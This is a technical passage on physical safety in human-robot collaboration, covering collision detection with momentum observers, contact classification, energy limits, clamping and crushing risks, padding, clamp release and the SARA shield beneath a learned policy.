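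The sensor may also have missed part of the impact. It took a reading every 4 ms, while the force on a free hand peaks within about 4 ms. It sat between the arm and the gripper, so it did not register the part of the force that slowed the gripper.

The shield does not stop a slow push. If the gripper presses a trapped hand at 1 mm/s, its kinetic energy is less than a millionth of a joule, and the shield passes every command. At a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the force grows by 75 N each second and reaches 50 N after 0.67 s. Because the robot uses position control, it keeps pushing toward its target until a separate force limit or protective stop intervenes or its motors can push no harder.

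## Telling intended contact from accidental collision

A protective stop helps only if the robot can recognise a contact that should not be happening. This is fairly easy for an arm moving through free air, where any outside force means it has hit something. But a robot wiping a table with 15 N is subject to an outside force the whole time it wipes. A stop threshold of 10 N would prevent it from wiping, while a threshold of 25 N would also allow its elbow to press into someone's side with 20 N.

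*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) divides collision handling into phases. After first contact, the robot detects it, finds the affected part of the arm, estimates the force, classifies the contact, reacts, and decides how to continue. The first three steps work the same way in any task, but classification depends on what the robot is supposed to be touching.

### The momentum observer

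A robot could in principle calculate the external torque from Newton's law by comparing its acceleration with what the motors and gravity should produce. But most robots measure only joint position, and calculating acceleration from position amplifies small errors. For the rod from the previous section, which has an inertia of 2 kg·m², a jump of 0.00001 rad in the reading within 1 ms would look like a torque of 20 N·m.

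De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2006), in *Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm*, instead monitored the arm's total energy and its generalized momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which requires only velocity. From the equation of motion and the identity Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, the momentum changes at the rate

ṗ = τ_c + τ_ext + Cᵀq̇ − g − Dq̇

where τ_c is the motor torque, τ_ext = JᵀF the joint torque caused by contact, and g the torque due to gravity. The controller can measure or model every term on the right except τ_ext. It therefore computes a residual r for each joint:

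r(t) = K_o [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_c + Cᵀq̇ − g − Dq̇ + r) ds]

The integral is the change in momentum that the known torques and the current estimate r can explain. Any difference from the actual change raises or lowers r. Differentiating gives

ṙ = K_o(τ_ext − r)

so each residual approaches the outside torque at its joint with a time constant of 1/K_o, and decays to zero when contact ends. With K_o = 50 per second, the 0.00001 rad error that looked like 20 N·m shifts the rod's residual by only 1 N·m.

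The observer works with any controller, so it suits a learned policy whose movements nobody knows in advance, but it needs an accurate model of the arm and its load. When Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4 kg weight without entering it in the controller, the observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 N. A person pulling down on the robot's hand would produce the same reading, so a robot that picks things up has to update its model after every grasp.

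A higher gain K_o makes the observer faster but noisier. In simulated head impacts, the residual rose almost immediately with a gain of at least 500 per second, but sensor noise, model errors and delays limited the physical arm to gains between 25 and 75 per second. A steady torque of 10 N·m takes 20 ms to cross a threshold of 4 N·m at a gain of 25, and 7 ms at a gain of 75. A hard impact crosses the threshold sooner because its torque is much larger, while a steady torque of 3 N·m never crosses it.

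To set the threshold, an engineer moves the robot without contact, records the largest residual at each joint and adds a margin. For a seven-joint lightweight arm, Haddadin and colleagues used 5% of each joint's maximum torque, or 9 N·m at the two joints nearest the base and 1.75 N·m at the last three. They report no false alarms anywhere in the workspace, but their arm was not supposed to touch anything. If the wiping robot presses with 15 N at 0.5 m from its elbow joint, the torque there is 7.5 N·m, well above that joint's threshold of 4 N·m.

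### Finding the link and the contact point

A force on one link of the arm produces torque only at the joints between that link and the base, so the last joint with a residual above its threshold identifies the link. In one test, a person blocked the moving arm at its fourth link. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds and those beyond joint 4 did not, so the observer identified the correct link.

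Some contacts are hard to locate this way. A force whose line passes through a joint's axis produces no torque at that joint, so the observer may identify a link nearer the base. Contacts near the base also have little leverage. At 0.3 m from a joint with a threshold of 9 N·m, a person has to push with more than 30 N to exceed the threshold.

The observer locates the contact point on the assumption that the contact applies a force but no twisting moment. The joint torques then determine the force's line of action, and the contact point is where this line meets the surface of the link. The line usually crosses the surface twice, and the contact point is the crossing where the force pushes inward. With a 1 kg weight placed at six positions on a stationary arm, the location errors were between 0.4 and 1.2 cm.

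This method assumes a single contact, so it fails when the robot is already touching something with its tool. The tool force can produce torque at every joint, which hides a second contact at the elbow. With a force sensor at the wrist, the controller can calculate the joint torques caused by the tool force and subtract them from the residuals. The remainder comes from contact elsewhere on the arm, plus any errors in the sensor and the model.

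### How hard and how suddenly

The size of the estimated force gives a first indication of whether the contact is intended. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) treated moderate forces as deliberate and large ones as collisions. A moderate force against the direction of motion slowed the arm along its planned path, and a harder push moved it backward along the same path. Above a higher threshold, the arm switched to a collision reaction.

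One rule multiplies the planned speed by ½(1 + cos πΨ), where Ψ is the opposing force divided by the force that stops the arm. If 20 N stops the arm, a person can halve its speed by pushing against it with 10 N. However, the rule responds to any opposing force, so 5 N of friction under a sponge would slow a wiping robot by about 15%.

A second clue is how quickly the force rises. A high-pass filter, which removes slow changes from a signal, responds strongly to impacts and weakly to gradual pushes. Suppose the filter has a time constant of 20 ms and a threshold of 4 N·m. If a person builds up 10 N·m of torque over half a second, the filter's output never exceeds 0.4 N·m. If a collision produces the same torque in 5 ms, the output crosses the threshold after about 2 ms. The controller can run the ordinary observer alongside the filter to track slow pushes.

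The filter also suppresses errors in the arm's model, which change slowly compared with an impact. This allowed a lower detection threshold in the 2008 experiments, 5% of maximum torque instead of 10%.

The rise time is ambiguous during manipulation because the task itself causes sudden contacts. When a 3 kg arm touches down on a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the force peaks after about 27 ms. The force takes about as long to peak when a 10 kg arm hits a person's chest. If an arm slowly squeezes someone against a wall, the force rises gradually, as it does in a deliberate push.

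### Comparing the contact with what the task should produce

When a robot repeats the same motion, its controller can compare each run with an earlier one. The controller records the motor torques during a normal run, adds a margin above and below, and treats anything outside this band as abnormal. *Detection of Interaction Forces in Industrial Robotics* (Gordic, 2022) uses such a reference because it includes the forces of the task as well as the robot's own behaviour. If wiping normally takes 15 N at a certain moment, that force raises no alarm then, but it may raise one while the arm is returning through free air.

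Haddadin and colleagues note in their survey that a recorded band does not apply to movements the robot generates as it goes. A learned policy generates most of its movements this way and may wipe left to right in one run and right to left in the next, so the expected forces have to come from the current plan instead of a recording.

Of the studies described so far, Zanella and colleagues' comes closest to using a learned policy as its own reference, because they set the energy tank from the policy's normal runs. This gives a single energy total for the task, not a prediction of force at each moment, and they report no false-alarm rate. The adaptive compliance policy of Hou and colleagues outputs a set-point, reference pose and stiffness, which together imply an expected force that a monitor could compare with the measured force.

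Such a monitor would detect unexpected forces but miss harmful contact that the policy planned. If a policy plans to press a person's face with 80 N and the sensor measures 80 N, no alarm sounds. A policy may also predict forces badly in unfamiliar surroundings and cause false alarms. The comparison therefore has to run alongside a fixed force limit that does not depend on the policy.

### Unexpected energy use

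A designer who knows how much energy each part of a task should use can detect abnormal contact with an energy tank. Califano, van Dijk and Roozing (2022) use tanks this way, rather than to guarantee passivity, in *A task-based post-impact safety protocol based on energy tanks*. Their controller supplies energy to the tanks during the task and treats unwanted energy flows as signs of a collision or a departure from normal execution. After a collision, it switches to low impedance so that the arm yields easily. They tested the protocol on a seven-joint arm.

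Supplying energy to the tank gradually can make the warning come much sooner. Suppose a task normally uses 2 W for 10 s, and two seconds in, an unexpected contact raises the power to 7 W. A tank that started with 20 J still holds 16 J and takes another 2.3 s to empty. If the controller instead supplies only the energy the task normally needs at each moment, with a reserve of 0.05 J, the extra 5 W drains the reserve in 10 ms.

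A monitor that triggers only when the tank is empty will miss a blocked arm. Comparing actual with planned energy use can reveal the shortfall, but it cannot detect a contact that leaves the energy flow unchanged. Haddadin and colleagues demonstrated this limitation with an observer based on energy instead of momentum. It detected a force opposing the arm's motion but missed a growing push on the stationary arm and a strong vertical force while the arm moved horizontally.

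### Where the contact is and who is nearby

Contact location can distinguish cases that force and timing cannot. During wiping, only the sponge should touch anything, so any contact on the forearm is unexpected, however gentle. Touch-sensitive skin detects this contact directly, even while the tool is pressing on the table. Svarny and colleagues fitted sensing pads to a conventional industrial arm that could not otherwise have stopped soon enough after a collision to prevent harm. But a person guiding the robot by its forearm would also trigger the skin, so location alone is not enough to tell whether a contact is intended.

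Cameras or motion tracking can provide context before contact. In every control cycle, Thumm and colleagues' system calculates where the person and the robot could be by the time the robot can stop. If they could touch, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part and applies the corresponding energy limit. Because the system sorts contacts by how dangerous they could be, it does not have to guess whether the person intends them.

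A learned classifier can combine several of these clues. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) cites a 2015 study in which a system learned from touch to distinguish collisions from deliberate interaction, and another study that combined supervised learning with Bayesian decision theory. Such a classifier is hard to prove safe. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues argue that using machine learning to choose a collision reaction is incompatible with current safety standards, because it offers no guarantee against a dangerous choice.

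A robot that mistakes a collision for a deliberate push may keep pressing on someone, whereas the opposite error interrupts the work. The momentum observer tests measured delay and location but not how often either error occurs, since the robot did not have to distinguish deliberate pushes from collisions.

### What detection can still change

In the spring model used for the injury limits, a 3 kg arm that hits a free hand at 1 m/s produces a peak force of 194 N. The hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, so the reduced mass of the arm and hand is 0.5 kg. The table adds a detection delay of 5 ms and a stopping time of 200 ms, both measured in the survey's experiments on other impacts.

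| Time after first touch | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 ms | The force peaks at 194 N |
| 5 ms | The observer detects the collision |
| 8 ms | The hand separates from the arm, which continues at 0.67 m/s |
| 205 ms | The arm stops after travelling about 7 cm more |

The 5 ms delay comes from a test in which the arm hit a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s and contact lasted about 10 ms. The arm's joints are far more flexible than the dummy's forehead, so the force reached the torque sensors late. This lag caused much of the delay, and a faster computer would not remove it.

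Even after detection, the motors have little time to act. Braking immediately with 100 N would slow the 3 kg arm by only 0.1 m/s in the 3 ms before the hand separates. According to the 2008 paper, even instant detection would not reduce the injury measures for rigid head impacts lasting 4 to 10 ms. Vorndamme and colleagues likewise treat the first phase of an impact as beyond the controller's influence.

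Softer body parts allow more time to react. The force on a chest peaks after 17 to 28 ms, so detection at 5 ms leaves at least 12 ms, in which a 100 N braking force could slow the arm by 0.4 m/s. Detection also limits the force after the peak. When an arm struck a dummy's head at 0.2 m/s in the 2008 tests, the force on the neck kept growing after a short impact peak as the robot bent the neck. This force was much lower when the arm went limp after detection.

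### Stop, go limp, retreat or continue softly

The best reaction depends on where the person is and what the robot is holding. The table continues the example of the free hand, with the arm moving at 0.67 m/s after the impact.

| Reaction | What the arm does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes within about 7 cm and holds its position | Can keep a person trapped |
| Go limp | Cancels gravity and otherwise drifts, covering up to 13 cm in 200 ms | Can drift into something else |
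| Retreat | Brakes, then moves away from the measured force | Can hit someone behind it |
| Continue softly | Carries on with low stiffness | Keeps moving after an accident |

Svarny and colleagues describe three ways an industrial robot can stop. The first cuts the power at once, so that each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its path. The second brakes under control before cutting the power, and the third brakes under control and keeps the power on. They found that the type of stop had an important effect on the forces after impact. A robot's settings also matter, since one preset on their UR10e arm allowed up to 300 ms and 0.3 m for stopping, while another allowed up to 1 s and 2 m.

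A limp arm is easy to push away, but it doesn't slow itself down. Adding 20 N·s/m of damping would stop the 3 kg arm after about 10 cm. The controller also has to know the weight of whatever the robot is holding. If its model leaves out a 2 kg tool, the limp arm sinks under an unbalanced force of about 20 N.

The 2008 controller retreats by moving the arm in the direction of the estimated external force. This relieves the contact quickly if the estimate is right. If the arm is touching two things, such as a hand on one side and a table on the other, moving in the direction of the combined force may press it harder against one of them.

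Continuing to move at low stiffness is appropriate when a person has brushed against the arm or wants to guide it. The robot must also limit how far its set-point can move ahead of the arm, since even at a stiffness of 100 N/m the force reaches 100 N if the set-point is 1 m beyond the person.

According to Vorndamme and colleagues, stopping is the only one of these reactions that industry uses and the standards define. They propose choosing a reaction for each type of collision in advance and testing each pairing of collision and reaction against measurable safety limits. In their design, a loop running at around 1,000 Hz takes over from the planner when it detects a collision, applies the chosen reaction, and returns control once the situation is safe. They demonstrated the method with ten reactions in a task where a person and a robot pick and place objects together.

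The same arrangement could protect a person from a learned policy that is too slow to react itself. Returning control to the policy is difficult because the arm may be in a posture that never occurred in training. If the policy also cannot observe that a collision happened, it may repeat the movement that caused it. Haddadin and colleagues describe the choice between resuming and abandoning the task as a relatively open problem that needs information about the surroundings as well as control.

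## Clamping, slow crushing and other harms that energy bounds miss

A robot that does not detect a trapped hand can crush it without exceeding an energy limit. In the opening chapter's example, the set-point was 20 cm past a trapped hand and the controller's stiffness was 500 N/m, so the robot pushed with 100 N. At 1,000 N/m, it would push with 200 N. Kinetic energy and power are zero in both cases, so the robot remains passive however long it presses.

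Reaching that force takes little energy. The 2016 ISO specification gives the hand a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, so 200 N compresses it by 2.7 mm and stores 0.27 J. The sustained limit of 140 N stores only 0.13 J. The maze robot of Zhang and colleagues had an energy budget of 6 J, which would produce about 950 N if all of it went into compressing a hand. These figures are illustrative and treat the hand as a linear spring, and 950 N is a worst case. A real hand would be injured well below that force, and Zhang and colleagues counted maze runs above 40 N as failures. A power limit only delays the harm, since 0.5 W supplies 0.13 J in about a quarter of a second.

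The same arithmetic for other body regions shows how small a budget would have to be to limit sustained force.

| Body region | Sustained limit | Energy stored at that limit | Force if 1 J compresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.03 J | 387 N |
| Hand | 140 N | 0.13 J | 387 N |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 0.32 J | 283 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.39 J | 224 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 0.61 J | 141 N |

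Some tanks would not register the work done on the hand. Benzi and colleagues designed theirs to cap kinetic energy, so their controller refills the tank by the amount of energy the arm transfers to whatever it touches. When the arm slowly compresses a hand, the motors draw energy from the tank, the hand absorbs the same amount, and the controller returns that amount to the tank. According to their equations, the tank's level hardly changes while the force rises.

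Posture can make the crushing force much larger. When an arm is almost straight, its elbow may lie only 5 cm from the line between shoulder and hand. An elbow torque of 20 N·m then pushes along that line with 400 N. The contact is also hard to detect, because 80 N on the hand produces only 4 N·m at the elbow. Kirschner and colleagues therefore check for such postures in their risk assessment for sustained pressing on a trapped body part.

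### Edges, points and powered tools

A force limit is not enough when the contact area is small. A screwdriver tip that touches 1 mm² of skin with 10 N produces a pressure of 1,000 N/cm². The thresholds in the standards come from contact areas of at least 1 cm², according to *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*. For smaller areas, a designer has to limit the pressure, usually by rounding or covering the part.

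How long a sharp part presses also matters. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a sharp part that briefly touches a trapped body part may only scrape the skin, but it will probably cut or stab if it keeps pressing. If the person can move away, the cut is less severe.

The injury data for trapped tissue mainly cover the initial impact. In the drop tests on pig claws and chicken drumsticks, the weight stayed on the tissue after impact and pressed with roughly 6 to 36 N. The impact forces were 6 to 30 times higher, so the researchers attributed the injuries to the impact. The resulting limits may not protect someone from a blade that makes contact slowly and then keeps pressing.

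Sliding can also abrade the skin. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* reports abrasions from angled impacts on free-moving pig tissue, whereas the earlier perpendicular tests had produced none. Impacts at 70° caused 80 cuts and 19 abrasions, while those at 45° caused 27 cuts and 31 abrasions. When the body part cannot recoil, the skin also shifts over the stiffer tendon and bone beneath it. A robot that scrubs therefore needs limits on both sideways force and pressure.

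Powered tools carry energy that the arm's tank does not include. A 100 g grinding disc with a radius of 6 cm stores about 100 J at 10,000 revolutions per minute, even if the arm holding it is still. The designer has to limit the disc's speed or stop it when a person comes near. A soldering iron can burn skin with almost no force, so the designer has to limit its temperature and the time it touches the skin.

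### Prolonged pressing, breakage and falls

The 2016 specification applies the same force limit after the first half second of contact, whether the contact lasts one second or one hour. A force that is harmless for a moment can restrict blood flow and damage tissue if it is sustained, so a robot that supports or washes a patient also needs a limit on pressure over time.

Energy bounds can also miss harm from repeated contact. If a washing robot rubs with 5 N of friction over 20 cm, each stroke does 1 J of work on the skin. A supervisor that budgets energy separately for each stroke would allow every stroke, even the three-hundredth over the same patch. Preventing this harm requires a limit on the number of strokes or the total rubbing work per patch of skin.

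Fragile objects can break at energies far below those that hurt people. An object with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m that cracks at 15 N stores only about 1 mJ before it breaks. The robot has to limit the force of each finger, or the pressure if the fingertips are small, while still gripping hard enough to hold the object. If two fingers lift a 2 kg object with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each must press with about 20 N. If the object cracks at 15 N, this grip can't lift it without breaking it, and the robot has to support the object from below or use a different gripper.

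A dropped load releases potential energy that a kinetic-energy cap doesn't count. A 2 kg load carried at 0.2 m/s has 0.04 J of kinetic energy, but after falling 1 m it has about 20 J and hits a foot at 4.4 m/s. The relevant limits are on the load's mass, its height above a person and the minimum grip force. Cutting motor torque when an energy tank is empty can cause the robot to drop the load.

A gentle push can also make someone fall. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg and can shift the point of support under their feet by 10 cm. A steady push of about 53 N at a height of 1.3 m tips them over unless they lean into it or take a step. That force is well below the sustained limit for the chest. The robot would need limits on the tipping moment, which is force times height, and on how long it pushes. If the person is leaning on the arm, they could fall if it suddenly gives way, so the robot would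 have to maintain a minimum supporting force.

### Bounding the set-point and the static force

The simplest way to prevent the 200 N push is to limit how far the set-point can move beyond the tool. For a force limit F_max and stiffness K, the maximum distance is F_max/K. With a 140 N limit, this is 14 cm at 1,000 N/m and 47 cm at 300 N/m. If a learned policy also chooses the stiffness, the controller has to limit the product of stiffness and distance, since increasing either can raise the force.

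A limit of this kind covers only the spring force at the tool. If the spring pulls with 20 N at the tip of a 1 m arm that turns about one joint, the torque at the joint is 20 N·m, and a hand trapped 25 cm from the joint receives 80 N. An error in the payload model also adds force. The designer therefore also needs to limit joint torque and check the measured force, although a wrist sensor cannot detect a hand trapped under the forearm.

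Built-in force limits can be too high for a particular contact. Svarny and colleagues list the safety presets of the UR10e, one of which limits tool and elbow force to 120 N and another to 250 N. The 250 N preset is above the sustained limit for every body region in the table, and the 120 N preset is above the limits for the face and abdomen.

A low limit also restricts the task. A robot that needs 150 N to push a connector fully into its socket cannot stay below 140 N, so the designer must keep hands out of the gap or allow the higher force only once the connector has entered the socket. Some *PaCo-VLA* trials stayed passive but exceeded force or torque limits, and a static limit addresses failures of this kind.

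### What soft coverings change

Soft coverings reduce the first force peak of a collision much more reliably than they prevent clamping. In the collision tests described earlier, Svarny and colleagues used air-filled pads on a UR10e, a KUKA iiwa and a conventional KUKA industrial robot weighing about 255 kg. The pads can serve as plain padding or trigger a stop when the pressure inside them rises. A few newtons were enough to trigger a stop at the points tested.

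The force-measuring instrument sat on a 5.3 kg sliding mass to imitate a person who can move away. Almost all of the reduction in peak force mentioned earlier came from the padding, and letting the pad trigger a stop made almost no further difference.

When the instrument could not move away, the result depended on how the robot stopped. The table gives the average reduction in peak force compared with the same robot without a pad.

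| Robot and its own reaction to collision | Padding only | Pad also triggers the strictest stop tested |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e, least restrictive preset | 6% | 56% |
| KUKA iiwa, cuts power at once | 32% | 40% |
| KUKA iiwa, brakes before cutting power | 26% | 67% |

The UR10e normally bounced back after hitting the fixed instrument, which ended the contact. The emergency stop, the strictest stop, made the peak force much lower, but the arm then held the instrument in place with less than 140 N. The iiwa stayed at the point of impact and in some tests pressed with more than 140 N, even with a pad. The heavy industrial robot also kept pushing.

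A pad cannot reduce a static force. Once everything is still, the pad presses on the person with the same force as the robot presses on the pad. The pad can still spread that force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure. The 3,000 N/m pad described earlier is fully compressed at 48 N. Padding alone does not stop the robot, so an arm may push a person along its path until it traps them against something. Padding also cannot cover the working end of a knife or screwdriver.

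### Releasing instead of stopping

A robot that has clamped someone should release them, because a braked arm can keep them trapped. Cutting the power may make this worse if the brakes lock the joints, since the person then cannot push the arm away and has to wait for someone to free them.

How far the robot must retreat depends on its controller. A stiff, position-controlled arm that has compressed a hand by 2.7 mm can relieve the force by backing up about 3 mm. But in the opening example, the impedance controller's set-point is 20 cm past the hand. Moving it back at 0.25 m/s would take 0.8 s, and the force would fall only gradually. The controller can release the hand much faster by moving the set-point to the arm's current position in one step, which removes the virtual spring's force at once. The robot can then retreat.

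Two studies tested how to release clamped body parts from parallel robots, which have a platform held by several jointed legs. A leg can trap a hand as the angle between its segments closes. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*, neural networks recognised clamping with 80% accuracy and identified the clamping leg with 90% accuracy. The robot could then turn its platform to open the angle in that leg.

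Retracting the platform worked better than opening the leg because it did not require finding the leg. Letting the robot go limp ended ordinary collisions 40 ms sooner than retracting the platform, but it did not completely free a clamped object, whereas retracting the platform or opening the leg did.

*SafePR* (2025) reports 72 collision and clamping experiments, in which detecting and removing a clamp took up to 300 ms. In one trial, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 ms and then rose again because the release was incomplete. A controller should therefore keep checking the force after the robot first retreats. Releasing a clamp also requires free space behind the robot, which may not exist in a crowded workplace.

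### The SARA shield

A robot can also avoid hitting a trapped person hard by slowing down wherever trapping is possible. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* notes that the most severe injuries occur when a body part cannot recoil. The SARA shield by Thumm and colleagues, mentioned earlier, checks before contact whether a body part could be trapped. It uses reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every position and speed that a robot or person could reach within a given time.

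The shield runs below the learned policy, about 167 times per second in the physical tests. In each cycle, it does the following:

1. It plans one short step toward the policy's goal, followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes the robot to a standstill along the same path.
2. It calculates all the space that each robot link and each part of the person's body could occupy until the robot has stopped.
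3. Wherever those spaces overlap, it determines whether the robot could trap the body part.
4. It checks that the link's kinetic energy stays below the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.
5. If every check passes, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last fail-safe manoeuvre that passed.

The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and takes a new step only after a check that it can stop safely afterwards. As long as the assumptions hold, it therefore always has a safe manoeuvre available. The calculation allows for every part of a person's body moving at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. If the robot needs 200 ms to stop, a hand could by then be anywhere within 32 cm of its measured position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.

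### Deciding whether a person could be trapped

The shield checks whether a body part could be trapped between the robot and a fixed surface or between two robot links. It treats trapping as possible unless it can rule it out. It can rule out trapping against a fixed surface by showing that the body part cannot reach the surface in time, or that the gap between the surface and the robot stays wider than the body part. The shield uses body dimensions that 95% of people do not exceed, so an operator has to flag larger users.

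It can also rule out trapping when the whole link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because a rotating link can move away at one end while the other end closes in. The shield represents each link as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Let ℓ be the distance between the centres of the two ends and r the radius. If one centre moves with velocity ṗ and the link rotates at angular velocity ω, every point moves away from a surface with normal direction n when

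nᵀṗ − (r + ℓ)‖n × ω‖ > 0

Suppose r + ℓ is 0.35 m and the reference end moves away at 0.2 m/s. If the link turns at 0.5 rad/s about an axis parallel to the surface, the result is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.025 m/s, so this link cannot trap anyone against that surface. At 1 rad/s, the result is −0.15 m/s, so the shield must treat trapping as possible. The full version also subtracts margins for measurement errors and for changes in speed during the interval.

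Several body parts, such as two hands on top of each other, can be trapped together even in a gap too wide to trap one alone. The shield therefore groups body parts that could touch, adds their thicknesses and applies the lowest energy limit in the group.

The shield uses the energy limits given earlier and a limit of 0.11 J for blunt contact with the face. It compares the kinetic energy of the joints that can move the link in question with these limits. Unlike the safe motion unit, it does not need to predict the direction of the collision.

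### Results, and what the shield leaves to others

The shield let the robot work much faster than it could under rules that prevent contact. Thumm and colleagues used the previously described recordings of six people to simulate how far a robot with a blunt tool would get along its path, compared with an unrestricted robot.

| Rule | Distance covered |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
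| Stop just in time to prevent contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The full shield reached 92.5% with sharp tools. On a physical robot with an edged tool, it reached 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping just in time. It is unclear why sorting contacts helped the blunt tool, because the published blunt limits are the same for trapped and free body parts.

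Thumm and colleagues then drove the robot into a force-measuring instrument that imitated five trapped body parts, using four tool shapes and five trials for each combination. No force exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so the tests checked the speed reduction but not how well the system tracks a person. The force limits for sharp tools came from the energy limits through the spring formula, so the tests don't show that those limits prevent cuts.

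For free body parts, Thumm and colleagues let the robot strike pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kg and calculated the energy from how high each pendulum swung. The energy always stayed below the shield's limit. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a pendulum may receive only part of the robot's energy. It receives a quarter if the robot and pendulum have equal mass and move together after impact. The measured energy was well below the limit at higher speeds, and they suggest that their assumption of an elastic collision may be wrong.

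The shield's guarantee depends on measuring the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system, which a home or hospital is unlikely to have. The shield also needs a model of every fixed surface that could trap someone. If a heavy trolley is missing from the model, the shield may treat a hand between the trolley and the robot as free to move, and let a sharp tool carry too much energy. For a patient lying on a mattress, it would have to treat trapping as possible most of the time.

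The guarantee does not cover sustained force, because the shield treats a stopped robot as safe even though it can keep pressing on a trapped hand. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a separate reaction that used a force sensor on the end-effector and responded within 100 ms. At 5 cm/s, a completely rigid robot would travel 5 mm in that time and could press on a hand with 375 N. To stay below the 280 N impact limit, it would have to approach at less than 4 cm/s. A softer controller permits a higher speed because the arm yields while the reaction is starting. If the robot's forearm traps the hand, the end-effector sensor may not register the force, so the robot also needs joint-torque sensing or touch-sensitive skin.
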